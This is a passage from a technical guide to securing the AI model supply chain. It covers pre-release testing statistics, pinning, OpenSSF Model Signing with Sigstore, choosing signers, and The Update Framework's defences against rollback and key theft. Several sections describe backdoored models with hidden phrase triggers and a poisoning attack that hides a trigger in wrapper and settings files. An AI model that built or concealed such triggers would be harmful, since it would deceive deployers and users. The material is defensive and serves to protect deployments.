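If the new version fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that n randomly chosen test requests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that fails on 1% of requests, the chance of 300 tests without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if 300 tests produce no failures, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

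This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions. If the tests are all in English, they don't measure how the model handles requests in Spanish.

A deployer may also want to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, which takes more tests. If the old version fails on 2% of requests and the new one on 4%, testers need about 1,140 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They often need fewer if they give both versions the same requests and look at the cases where only one fails.

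Random tests are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a phrase that appears in one request in a million. The chance that 300 random tests include the phrase is about 0.03%, so the model will almost certainly pass. The deployer will be right that it fails on less than 1% of ordinary requests, but that rate is a poor measure of the danger because an attacker who knows the phrase can send it at any time. Guessing the phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ different four-word sequences.

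Tests are more likely to succeed if the trigger is common. The phrase "What is", which activated the timdedid models, would probably appear several times in 300 requests. Testers would still have to watch the commands the model tried to run as well as its written answers.

### Releasing in stages and going back

After the tests, the deployer can send a small share of real requests to the new version. If it sends 1% of 100,000 daily requests, the new version receives 1,000 a day, and a fault that affects one request in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of occurring at least once within three days. To notice such a fault, staff should compare the two versions on things they can measure automatically, such as errors, refusals and answer length. If the model can take actions, staff can also require human approval for the riskier ones during this period.

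The old version should stay ready to use until the new one has handled all the traffic for some time. That means keeping its weights, tokenizer, template, settings and adapters, along with a version of the serving software that can load them. Staff should practise switching back before they need to.

Returning to the previous version restores the old model's behaviour but does not undo what the new one did, such as deleting records or sending messages. If loading the new version ran malware, the deployer has to treat the machine as compromised, even after removing the model.

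### Does pinning delay security fixes?

Pinning also keeps out good updates. If a publisher repairs a dangerous fault, a deployer that follows "main" may receive the repair the next time its servers start, while one that has pinned a version has to wait for its staff to move the pin. If nobody is responsible for doing that, the faulty version could stay in use for years.

Many developers keep using models with known problems. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them in 5,040 repositories. A name in code does not prove that anybody runs the model, and the most frequently mentioned one is a test model that Hugging Face made. Still, one flagged model for sentiment analysis appeared in 449 repositories.

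Nguyen and colleagues also studied how the code used these models and found no check of a file's digest or origin in the recurring patterns they extracted. They add that no mechanism alerts developers when their software loads a flagged model, so a warning on the model's page can easily go unread. They did not measure how many projects had pinned their models or how long fixes took to arrive, so the study cannot show that pinning caused the problem.

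Following "main" would have solved only part of the problem, because developers get a repair that way only if the publisher posts one in the same repository. The flagged sentiment model had 24 derived models in other repositories, and only four of them had moved to the safer Safetensors format. Many of the risks also came from how developers loaded the model. Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could run hidden commands. In 261 of them, the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard that the software offered, and so could have reduced the risk without changing the model.

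Pinning a model need not delay updates to the software that loads it, and those updates can be more urgent. One of the Diffusers flaws let a model bypass the check on custom code even when the model was loaded from a local copy, so keeping models in an internal store would not have prevented it. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026, according to Mascellino. Many users are slow to install such fixes. Digregorio and colleagues found that, after Keras released a version with important security fixes, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

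Some of the delay happens before an update reaches the hub. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) studied 904 models whose developers also maintained code on GitHub. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some never did. The study compared when activity occurred on the two sites and did not trace individual fixes, so the average is only a rough guide to how late a security fix might be. A deployer should watch the publisher's GitHub repository and security announcements as well as the model's page.

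Pinning is still the better choice if somebody is responsible for watching for updates. A program can compare the pinned commit with "main" every day and alert that person to any difference. Waiting a few days before installing an ordinary update is useful because other people may find a problem first, as happened with the Mir2k models. For an urgent security fix, the deployer can skip the wait and shorten the staged release, but should still compare and scan the files because an attacker could describe a malicious update as an urgent fix. If these checks take too long, the deployer can switch the model off until they are finished.

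### Where the first digest comes from

A pin preserves whatever the deployer first accepted. If an intruder replaced the weights before the deployer recorded their digest, every later check would pass with the intruder's weights in place. Copying the digest from the model's page would not help if the intruder had changed that digest too. Hugging Face's verification command has the same limit, since the checksums it uses come from the hub.

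The deployer needs a digest from a source the intruder does not control. The publisher may list digests on its own website, or another organisation may have recorded them before the break-in. Another copy from the same hub does not help if both copies were downloaded after the files changed. A copy from a second hub is better evidence, unless that hub copied its files from the first.

A new update may have no earlier copy to compare it with. The deployer then has to rely on something the publisher produced that an intruder at the hub could not forge, such as a digital signature on the manifest.

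## Verify who published the update

A signature protects a deployer from a compromised hub only if the deployer knows whose signature to expect. The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, announced in June 2025. An OMS signature is a separate file, often named "model.sig", so a publisher can add one without changing the model.

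### What a signature file contains

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers all the files of a release together. The signing program builds it in five layers:

1. File digests. The program computes a digest of each file, usually with SHA-256. It can divide a very large file and compute a digest for each part, so that several processors share the work.
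2. Manifest. It lists the path of every file beside its digest.
3. In-toto statement. It puts the manifest into in-toto, a standard form for claims about software. The form has room for other information, such as a model card, which the developers hope to include later.
4. Signed envelope. It signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together, in a format with the name Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE).
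5. Bundle. It adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature and saves everything as one text file.

According to Gan and Ghodsi, the last layer can contain a certificate chain or a public key. A key that arrives in the bundle is no evidence of who owns it, because an impostor would include their own key.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, IBM and other companies, explains why one signature should cover the whole list. If each file had its own signature, recipients would have to fetch and check many signatures, and the files could get out of sync. An attacker could also combine the weights of one release with the chat template of another, and both files would have valid signatures. With a single signed manifest, recipients can detect the mixture because one of the files won't match its listed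 digest.

### Signing and checking a release

The standard program for OMS is model-signing, from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the October 2025 release, which its developers still class as alpha software. The program has two commands, "sign" and "verify". The user can follow either command with a method, "sigstore", "key" or "certificate", and the program uses "sigstore" if none is given.

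A publisher can sign a folder of model files with the command `model_signing sign my-model`. The program opens a login page in the browser, builds the five layers and writes the signature file. An automated training system can supply a login token instead, as Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains.

The deployer uses one of these commands, depending on how the publisher signed:

```
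model_signing verify sigstore my-model --signature model.sig \
    --identity NAME --identity_provider PROVIDER

model_signing verify key my-model --signature model.sig \
    --public_key publisher.pub

model_signing verify certificate my-model --signature model.sig \
    --certificate_chain root.pem
```

The program first checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected key or identity. It then computes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. The check fails if any file has changed, is missing or is not on the list.

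The official instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* and the introduction by Maruseac and colleagues leave the word "certificate" out of their certificate commands. The current program would treat those as Sigstore commands, so staff need to add the word. They should also make sure that any script stops if verification fails for any reason, including a mistyped command. Otherwise, the script could load an unverified model.

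IBM publishes a complete command for its Granite models, with the exact identity and login service to expect, though it calls the feature experimental. The identity is an email address, which IBM writes in lowercase in its explanation but with capitals in the command. A program that compares addresses character by character would accept only one of these, so staff should copy the address from the command.

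IBM's command also makes the program ignore two Git paths. The check won't detect changes to files under an ignored path, so the list of ignored paths should be as short as possible.

If a deployer downloads only part of a release, such as the Safetensors copy of the weights, the ordinary check fails because the other files are missing. The simplest solution is to verify the complete release in the internal store and then copy the files needed to the serving machines.

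### Why the signature must cover every file

Suppose a release has three files, and an attacker changes only the chat template on a mirror. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| File | Digest in the publisher's manifest | Digest on the deployer's disk |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| tokenizer.json | 40b9 | 40b9 |
| chat_template.jinja | d35a | 91f6 |

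If the publisher signed all three files, verification fails because the template's digests differ. The attacker could change the template's digest in the manifest from d35a to 91f6, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the attacker signed the new manifest with another key, a deployer that accepts only the publisher's key would reject it.

If the publisher signed only the weights, the manifest has one line. The deployer checks model.safetensors, finds 7c1e in both places and gets the message "Verification succeeded", even though the template has changed. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues built would have passed a check like this.

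*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests a more elaborate attack on unsigned files. The attacker republishes an unmodified model with two altered files: a wrapper (code that prepares prompts and formats answers) and a settings file. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. The settings file contains two digests, one computed from the marker with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. When the application runs, the wrapper recomputes both digests and changes the model's answer only if they match the stored ones. A reviewer who checks only the settings file sees no readable trigger.

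In the experiments the change was harmless, usually a banner above the answer. Without any defence, it appeared in 91% to 100% of cases on the five main models. With signatures on the weights but not on the wrapper or settings, it appeared in 75% to 82%. A signature on the weights has no effect on the wrapper, so this drop is not evidence that partial signing helped. Arif and colleagues attribute the cases where the change did not appear to the way answers were formatted, read or filtered afterwards.

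The researchers conclude that signing the whole bundle and checking it when the application runs would block the attack. This follows from how signatures work, but they did not measure it. The defense also requires the deployer to insist on the original publisher's signature, because an attacker who republishes a model could validly sign every file in the altered bundle.

Many wrappers come from example code or from the deployer's own developers, so the model publisher's signature does not cover them. The deployer has to pin and sign these files itself. The publisher's signature does not cover a quantised copy of the model either. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) addresses this gap.

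### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS uses the same manifest and bundle whichever way the publisher signs. What differs is how the deployer connects the signature to a name.

With a bare key, no outside company vouches for the publisher's public key, so the deployer has to get it from the publisher by a route that an attacker at the hub does not control. After that, verification needs no network connection. The main disadvantage is that every deployer has to obtain the new key safely whenever the publisher changes it. The signing program lets the publisher keep the private key in a hardware device, which makes it harder to copy.

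When a publisher signs with an organisation's certificate, the deployer trusts the certificate authority that issued it, which may be the publisher's own. The publisher can then replace its signing key without contacting every deployer, as long as the new certificate comes from the same authority. NVIDIA uses this method on NGC. Verification works offline once the deployer has the authority's certificate, but an offline machine may still accept a certificate that the authority has cancelled.

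The certificate commands published by NVIDIA and by Maruseac and colleagues specify a certificate chain but not the publisher's name. If the deployer supplies a large public authority's certificate, the program might therefore accept any signer that the authority has certified. It is safer to supply a certificate that only the expected publisher uses, or to check the publisher's name separately.

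Users following NVIDIA's instructions also download its certificate from an NGC address. An intruder who controlled both the models and that address could replace the certificate along with the signed files. A deployer should save the certificate when it first sets up the check, confirm it with NVIDIA by another route, and use the saved copy for later updates.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a publisher can sign a model by logging in instead of keeping a long-lived key. The publisher, or its automated training system, logs in with an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links that identity to a signing key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log. The signature bundle includes proof of the log entry, so deployers can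 verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

The publisher has no permanent signing key to protect, but its login account becomes just as important because anyone who takes it over can sign models as the publisher. The deployer also has to trust the identity provider to check logins properly and Sigstore to issue certificates only to the right people. Publishers can use the log to detect signatures they did not make, but only if somebody monitors it.

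Sigstore can work on an isolated network because the bundle contains the certificate and the log proof. Staff have to bring in the public keys of Sigstore's services beforehand and update their copies when the keys change. An organisation that doesn't want its signatures in a public log can run a private Sigstore service. It then has to give its deployers a configuration file with that service's addresses and keys.

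| Method | Who the deployer must trust | How it learns the right signer | Does it work offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher, to keep the private key safe | It gets the public key directly from the publisher | Yes |
| Organisation's certificate | The publisher and the certificate authority | It gets the authority's certificate and the publisher's exact name | Yes, but news of cancelled certificates may arrive late |
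| Sigstore | The publisher's account security, the identity provider and Sigstore's services | The publisher states its exact identity and login provider | Yes, if staff have saved the services' public keys |

A bare key works well for a deployer with a few suppliers and a direct contact at each, because it is easy to understand and requires trust in the fewest outside parties. Sigstore is more practical for public releases, because a publisher can post its identity once for thousands of deployers. Certificates suit large companies that already manage them for other software.

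### Choosing which signers to accept

Anyone with an account at a supported provider can get a Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature provides little assurance unless the deployer also checks that the identity in the certificate is the one it expects. According to Sigstore's documentation, verification has no sensible default settings for this reason, so users have to specify whom they trust.

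*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) cites software-security guidelines that give three ways to decide whose signature to expect on an update. A deployer can accept whoever signed the first release it saw and require the same signer afterwards. It can also learn the expected signer's identity from the producer, or read it from the source code if the project records it there.

Accepting the first signer is the easiest method and detects a later change of signer, but it fails if the first release came from an impostor. The owner of the false Privacy Filter repository could have given it a valid signature. A publisher's statement of who signs its releases is better, provided the deployer doesn't take it from the model's page on the hub, where an impostor who copies the model card can insert a different identity. The publisher's website is a better source, and a supply contract is better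 still. A source code repository is useful if the people or credentials that control it differ from those that control the model's page.

Account and repository names can also pass to new owners. When an automated process on GitHub signs a model, the signer's identity is a path that includes both names. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, reports a related weakness in npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Publishers can authorise a GitHub repository to release packages, and npm tied that permission to the repository's name rather than its permanent ID. A stranger who acquires an abandoned name might therefore inherit the trust attached to it, as with abandoned model names on Hugging Face. Deployers should review the identities they accept when a publisher renames a project or another company buys it.

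A deployer can keep a short list of the accepted signer for each model, where the deployer learned the signer's identity, and who approved it. Each key should be trusted only for specific models. If Moonshot's key were trusted for every model, a thief who stole it could sign a false update to Meta's Llama and the deployer would accept it. Accepting signatures from every email address at a company is also too broad, because most employees have no reason to release models.

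The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signer against the deployer's policy before checking the files. The policy can include rules unrelated to the signature, such as a ban on pickle files. It should also cover missing signatures. If a publisher has signed every release for a year and the next one arrives unsigned, the deployer should refuse it until the publisher explains why.

### Signatures that the hub makes

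Signing is extra work for publishers, so some hubs have considered doing it for them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google built with Kaggle. Authors upload models as usual, and the hub obtains a Sigstore certificate for the author's Kaggle account, signs the model and shows a "signed" label on its page. The hub's rules determine who may sign for an organisation.

If model hosting sites signed each upload, signatures would become common, and users could detect changes made to a model after upload. But an attacker with the author's password would get the same signature as the author. Nesbitt makes this point about software registries, where an upload with a stolen token receives the same registry signature as a genuine release.

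The reliability of these signatures also depends on the hub's own security. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, point out that if a registry signs a package itself, users cannot detect malicious changes the registry makes while handling it. In the Kaggle prototype the hub also confirms the author's identity, so an intruder with enough access might be able to sign as any author. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would then make the signatures less reliable just when deployers most needed them.

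A hub's signature is still better than none, and deployers should record it as evidence of which account uploaded the files. They should also ask important suppliers to sign the files before uploading them.

NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it on NGC, so the signature cannot reveal changes made between training and signing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, which shortens the period in which a change could go undetected.

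The signer of a model on NGC may not be its developer. For example, one of the signed models NVIDIA uses as an illustration is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature is good evidence that NVIDIA published that copy, but it doesn't establish that the files match Meta's release. The deployer could check that with a signature or digests from Meta.

### Claims about more than the files

The Coalition for Secure AI uses a "claimant model", in which every signature is part of a claim by a named party. The claim may be about integrity ("this release has this digest"), provenance ("we made this model by this process from these inputs") or another property ("this model scored 85% on this test"). The deployer decides whether to trust the claimant, checks the signature and then relies on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, so the deployer can stop trusting that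 party.

A deployer can trust a publisher for some claims and not for others. It might accept Meta's word on which files belong to a Llama release but want an outside laboratory's signature on safety test results. Outside parties can sign their own claims about a model without involving the publisher.

The paper sets out three levels of maturity, which build on each other:

| Level | What the signatures cover | Example of what a deployer can check |
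|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The files and the identity of the signer | Whether a new chat template came from the publisher |
| 2. Chaining and lineage | Links between a model and the models or data behind it | Which base model a fine-tuned version came from |
| 3. Structured claims and policy | Detailed statements about how the publisher made and tested the model | Whether the statements meet the deployer's rules, using an automatic check |

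The model-signing program currently provides level 1, and support for signed claims about provenance is planned for later versions. A deployer that asks suppliers for level 3 today will probably have to agree on a format with each one.

Even at level 3, a publisher could sign a false claim, such as an inaccurate description of its training data. The paper also overstates what publishers gain when it says that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help a publisher show that somebody else altered a model, but if the signed files were faulty to begin with, it is evidence against the publisher.

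### How many publishers sign

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face and found signed commits in only 132, or 0.21%. Just two organisations verified by Hugging Face had a repository with any signed commits.

The study linked the lack of signatures to spoofing, tampering and repudiation. An attacker who can write to a repository can push a commit under a maintainer's name, because Git accepts any author name. The attacker can also add harmful code or edit the history. In a dispute, an unsigned commit is weak evidence of who made it, since the person it names can plausibly deny it.

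Many of the existing signatures were unusable. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that only 20.2% of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 68.5% on Maven, a registry for Java software, and 50.2% on PyPI, the main registry for Python. A signature can fail if, for example, its key has expired or nobody can find the public key. On Docker Hub, where publishers had a dedicated signing tool, all the signatures were sound.

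Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what leads publishers to sign. Maven required signatures, and nearly every package there had one. News of major attacks had no visible effect on signing. Publishers who signed once tended to keep signing. This suggests that hubs could do more to increase signing than further warnings would.

There seems to be no newer count for Hugging Face. For software in general, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of about 5.87 billion commits. Nearly all the signed commits used PGP, an older system of personal keys, and only 0.02% used Sigstore or similar certificates. The 2023 figure counts repositories rather than commits, so we can't compare the two directly, but signing was clearly much rarer on Hugging Face. The figures also leave out OMS signatures, which publishers store as separate files.

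Hugging Face still supports commits signed with GPG, a version of PGP, and its *Signing commits with GPG* explains how to set this up. The hub compares each signature with the key in the author's profile and marks valid ones "Verified", according to the company's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, the company said it had no public page for users' keys. If that is still the case, a deployer that wants to check a commit without relying on the hub's records has to ask the author for the key.

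A signed commit also gives less assurance than an OMS signature. The commit identifier covers all the files, but Schorlemmer and colleagues note that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in one repository. A maintainer who signs a small fix to the template may never have checked the weights a colleague uploaded the month before.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on NGC, its own hub, since March 2025. The NGC catalogue marks signed versions, and users can download the signature with the model. Other publishers' models on NGC may not be signed.

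NVIDIA may soon control Hugging Face as well. In September, it announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). In the announcement, Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to all model builders but did not mention signing. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if competition authorities approve (Cornelißen, 2026, *Nvidia kauft Hugging Face, jetzt unterschrieben*).

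The purchase has therefore had no visible effect on signing so far. NVIDIA helped to write OMS and already uses it, so bringing it to Hugging Face would be a natural step, and the evidence from Maven suggests that requiring signatures would work. However, deployers that compare copies from the two hubs would have a weaker check if NVIDIA merged the hubs' storage or staff accounts, because one intruder might then be able to change both copies.

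Most updates on Hugging Face currently lack a usable signature from the publisher. A deployer can still compare digests from independent sources. Once it approves a release, it can sign the manifest with its own key so that its serving machines can reject unapproved files. This signature records only the deployer's approval, so it is not evidence of who published the model.

### Valid signatures on harmful releases

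A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the signing key or account signed these exact files, but not that the model is safe or that the signer is honest. Google (2025) states that signing a model during training protects users only if nobody has compromised the training systems.

Attackers have already released harmful software with valid signatures. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the OMS project, cites SolarWinds, whose network-management software attackers altered before it reached customers. The altered files had a valid digital certificate, which is partly why they went unnoticed for months.

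In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for image-recognition models. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own automated release process, so they had valid attestations, which are signed statements of where a package came from. The attackers uploaded later releases with a stolen token, and those had no attestations, as Nesbitt recounts.

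Requiring attestations would have blocked only the later releases. To catch the earlier ones, a deployer would have needed to scan the files, compare them with the previous version or wait a few days before installing them.

A signature also stays valid as a release gets older. An attacker can offer an outdated model that still has its old faults and the publisher's real signature. It will pass every check described so far unless the deployer knows that a newer version exists.

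## Refuse outdated releases and survive a stolen signing key

Suppose a publisher releases version 3 of a model because the chat template in version 2 let users pass off their own text as system instructions. Version 2 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls the deployer's mirror can keep serving it and exploit the flaw that the publisher has just described publicly.

The signature check would not catch an outdated release, because the verification commands in Sigstore's documentation do not test whether the model is the version the deployer wanted or how old the signature is. As Kliukovkin points out, any model the accepted signer has ever signed will therefore pass.

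| Attack | What the deployer gets | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Version 2, presented as the newest release | A trustworthy statement that version 3 exists |
| Freeze | No news of version 3, so it keeps running version 2 | A recent statement of which version is current |
| Substitution | A different model by the same publisher, under the requested name | A signed link between the name and the files |

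A mirror can easily substitute one model for another if the publisher signs many models with one identity. IBM's instructions for Granite give a single email address, so the signature check would succeed even if a mirror delivered a different model that IBM had signed with that address.

A deployer that runs version 3 can refuse version 2 by keeping a record of the newest version it has installed. Such a record doesn't help a deployer that is installing the model for the first time or doesn't know that version 3 exists.

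### The four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software updaters that gives clients a signed and dated statement of what is current. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) developed it from the updater for Tor, the anonymity network. They had examined update systems of the time, including those of Firefox and several Linux distributions. None used signed files to show that information about updates was recent. Most of those that protected this information at all relied on SSL, the predecessor of TLS, so an intruder on the server could resend old replies.

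The framework works with any file, including models. The publisher or hub puts small files, called metadata, beside the releases. Four roles sign the metadata, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | How exposed its keys are | What it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline and rarely used | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The path, size and digest of every release file | Offline, used for each release | Altered or substituted files |
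| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline if possible, though some projects automate it | Combinations of files that were never current together |
| Timestamp | The version number of the current snapshot file, usually with its digest | Online, used by a program every day or so | Freeze attacks |

Samuel and colleagues call the snapshot role "release", but it does the same job. The roles are separate because some keys are much easier to steal than others. A program has to sign the timestamp file so often that the signing key must stay on a connected machine. The framework therefore limits that key to confirming that a snapshot is current, so it cannot be used to approve a new model.

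Every metadata file also has a version number and an expiry date. The client refuses a file with a lower number than the one it holds, which stops rollback. It also refuses an expired file, which limits how long an attacker can keep serving an old one.

### The order of the client's checks

The client starts with a root file that it received by a trusted route, such as with the update software itself. The Update Framework's specification then sets this order:

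1. Record the time, and use it for every expiry check in this update.
2. Update the root file. The client downloads the next version, checks that enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys signed it, and repeats this until there is no newer one. If the last one has expired, it stops and reports a possible freeze attack.
3. Check the timestamp file. The client verifies the signature, rejects a lower version number as a rollback, and rejects an expired file as a freeze.
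4. Check the snapshot file. It must match the timestamp file and have a valid signature. The client rejects it if any targets file has a lower number than before or has disappeared from the list, or if the snapshot has expired.
5. Check the targets file in the same way, and find the entry for the wanted release.
6. Download the release, reading no more than the listed number of bytes, and compare the digest. The size limit prevents an attacker from filling the disk with endless data.

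The update software can use the release only after the last step. If a check fails, the framework reports the error and the deployer decides what to do. For a model, it is usually sensible to keep running the current version, install nothing, and alert somebody.

An intruder at the repository can also raise the version numbers far above their true values, so that later genuine updates look like rollbacks to the client. To recover from this "fast-forward attack", the publisher replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys, and clients then delete the stored files that have the inflated numbers.

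### How long a freeze attack can last

Suppose the timestamp file expires after 24 hours, and the publisher signs one at 09:00 on Monday. An attacker takes over the deployer's mirror at 10:00, and the publisher releases an urgent fix at 11:00. The attacker keeps serving the 09:00 file, so the client's hourly checks don't find the fix. The file expires at 09:00 on Tuesday, and the next check raises an error. The attacker has hidden the fix for about 22 hours, and could not have hidden it for much more than 24.

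After the error appears, someone still has to fetch the fix by another route. A deployer that checks once a week may not see the error for days, and an attacker who can set the machine's clock back can make an expired file look valid.

The specification's order of checks can also cause a problem. If the downloaded timestamp file has the same version number as the stored one, the client stops without an error, because this normally means that nothing has changed. Read literally, the specification applies this rule before checking whether the file has expired, so an attacker who replays the same file could avoid the expiry error. A deployer should test its update software by serving it the same timestamp file until after the file's expiry date.

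An attacker who steals the timestamp key can prolong the freeze by signing fresh timestamps for an old snapshot, but only until another role's file expires. For example, if snapshot files last 7 days and targets files last 90, the attacker can hide updates for up to 7 days with the timestamp key alone, or up to 90 days with the snapshot key as well.

Short expiry times are safer but cause more false alarms. If the publisher's signing program fails over a weekend, every deployer gets the same error that an attack would cause. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and considers the threat it protects against pretty narrow. Samuel and colleagues advise matching each file's expiry time to how often the file changes. If mirrors copy the repository once a day, for example, the timestamp has to last at least one or two days.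 A publisher that releases a model every few months could reasonably choose a week, since deployers often take that long to test an update.

### Requiring more than one signature

TUF lets each role require signatures from several keys. If a role requires two of its three keys, a thief must steal two to sign a false file, and the publisher can lose one and still sign.

If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two of three is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%. The same calculation gives these figures for other rules:

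| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Keys the publisher can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2 |

Extra keys increase the risk from theft if any one of them is enough to sign. This arrangement is common because a team may give each member a key so that somebody is always available to sign.

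Key thefts are often not independent. Suppose each key still has a 5% chance of theft, but 1 percentage point of that comes from a single break-in that would expose all three. The chance that a thief gets two or more keys rises from 0.7% to about 1.5%. Most of that risk comes from the shared break-in, and adding more keys in the same place would not reduce it.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a shared exposure of this kind. Malware in a common software library reached two employees' devices, and an intruder used their access to enter some of the company's source code repositories. Those repositories contained signing certificates, and OpenAI reported that its keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android were all affected. It found no malicious software signed with them. These keys protect applications rather than models, but requiring signatures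 from any two of them would have given little protection against this intrusion.

Attackers can sometimes get signatures without stealing a key. In 2008, an intruder at Red Hat, a Linux company, used its signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote access. Red Hat believed its special hardware had kept the key itself safe. Samuel and colleagues treat being able to get any file signed as equivalent to holding the key. Two signers who both approve whatever the build server sends them therefore provide little more protection than one. The signers should check the release separately and store their keys on different systems under different passwords. Samuel and colleagues also advise generating the keys with different software, in case one program makes weak keys.

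Sigstore follows much of this advice for the root keys of its own service. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the five keyholders come from different companies and academic institutions, and three of them must sign to add new top-level keys. Smaller publishers can start with thresholds for the root and targets roles. Samuel and colleagues found that thresholds help most there, and they consider a single key enough for the other two roles.

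### What a thief can do with each role's keys

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with stolen keys, assuming the attacker can also answer the client's requests and has enough keys to meet each role's threshold.

| Stolen keys | Can the attacker install a harmful release? | Can the attacker hide newer releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Yes, until another role's file expires |
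| Snapshot | No | No |
| Targets | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No, but the attacker can mix files from different dates | Yes, until the targets or root file expires |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Yes, until the root file expires |
| Root | Yes | Yes, with no limit |

The protection against theft of the targets keys is weaker than the table suggests, because many projects would run the timestamp and snapshot programs on one server. An attacker who has the targets keys and breaks into that server can publish a harmful release.

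### Replacing a stolen key

The publisher needs to announce a new key in a way the thief cannot imitate. Fedora, another Linux distribution, had no such method in 2008 when an intruder broke into its signing server. Fedora sent users the new key in a package signed with the old one. If the intruder had obtained the old key, they could have sent a false replacement in the same way.

In TUF, the publisher replaces the keys of other roles by signing a new root file with the root keys. To replace the root keys themselves, the publisher signs the new file with both the old and new root keys. If the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the publisher needs at least two signatures from the old set of keys and three from the new set. Clients apply these files one at a time, so a deployer on an isolated network can catch up after missing several replacements.

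An attacker who controls the repository can withhold the new root file from a deployer, whose machines will then keep accepting the stolen keys until their current root file expires. Samuel and colleagues consider it reasonable for root files to last several years, because signing them often would expose the root keys. The deployer could therefore remain at risk for years unless it learns of the theft some other way.

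If attackers have enough root keys to meet the threshold, the publisher has to deliver new keys by a separate route. The specification adds that it is safest to assume the attackers have already taken over the affected machines.

### Models signed before the theft

After a signing key is stolen, a deployer has to decide what to do with models it accepted earlier. A signature from a bare key has no independent record of when it was made. Somebody who steals the key in May can sign a harmful model and label it as a January release, so the deployer cannot apply a rule like "accept everything signed before May" from the signatures alone.

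Its own records solve most of the problem. If the deployer verified a model in January and recorded the digests, and the files still match, the later theft does not cast doubt on them. It can then:

1. Stop accepting new releases signed with the stolen key.
2. Ask the publisher for the earliest date on which the thief could have used the key, which may be well before anyone noticed.
3. Keep using models whose digests it recorded before that date.
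4. Withdraw models that arrived later until the publisher confirms their digests by another route or signs them again with a new key.
5. Block the digests of any known harmful releases.

If the serving machines check the publisher's signature every time they start, removing the key will also stop good models from loading. The deployer can avoid this by having the machines check the deployer's signature on the approved manifest instead.

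A publisher may not know whether an attacker has stolen its signing key. In March 2026, an automated process that signed OpenAI's macOS applications ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular software library. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attacker had probably not obtained the signing certificate, but replaced it anyway. It reviewed its past signings, listed the earliest version of each application signed with the new certificate, and gave users 30 days to update before it revoked the old one. The signing process had requested software by a movable tag instead of a fixed commit, a mistake that pinning prevents.

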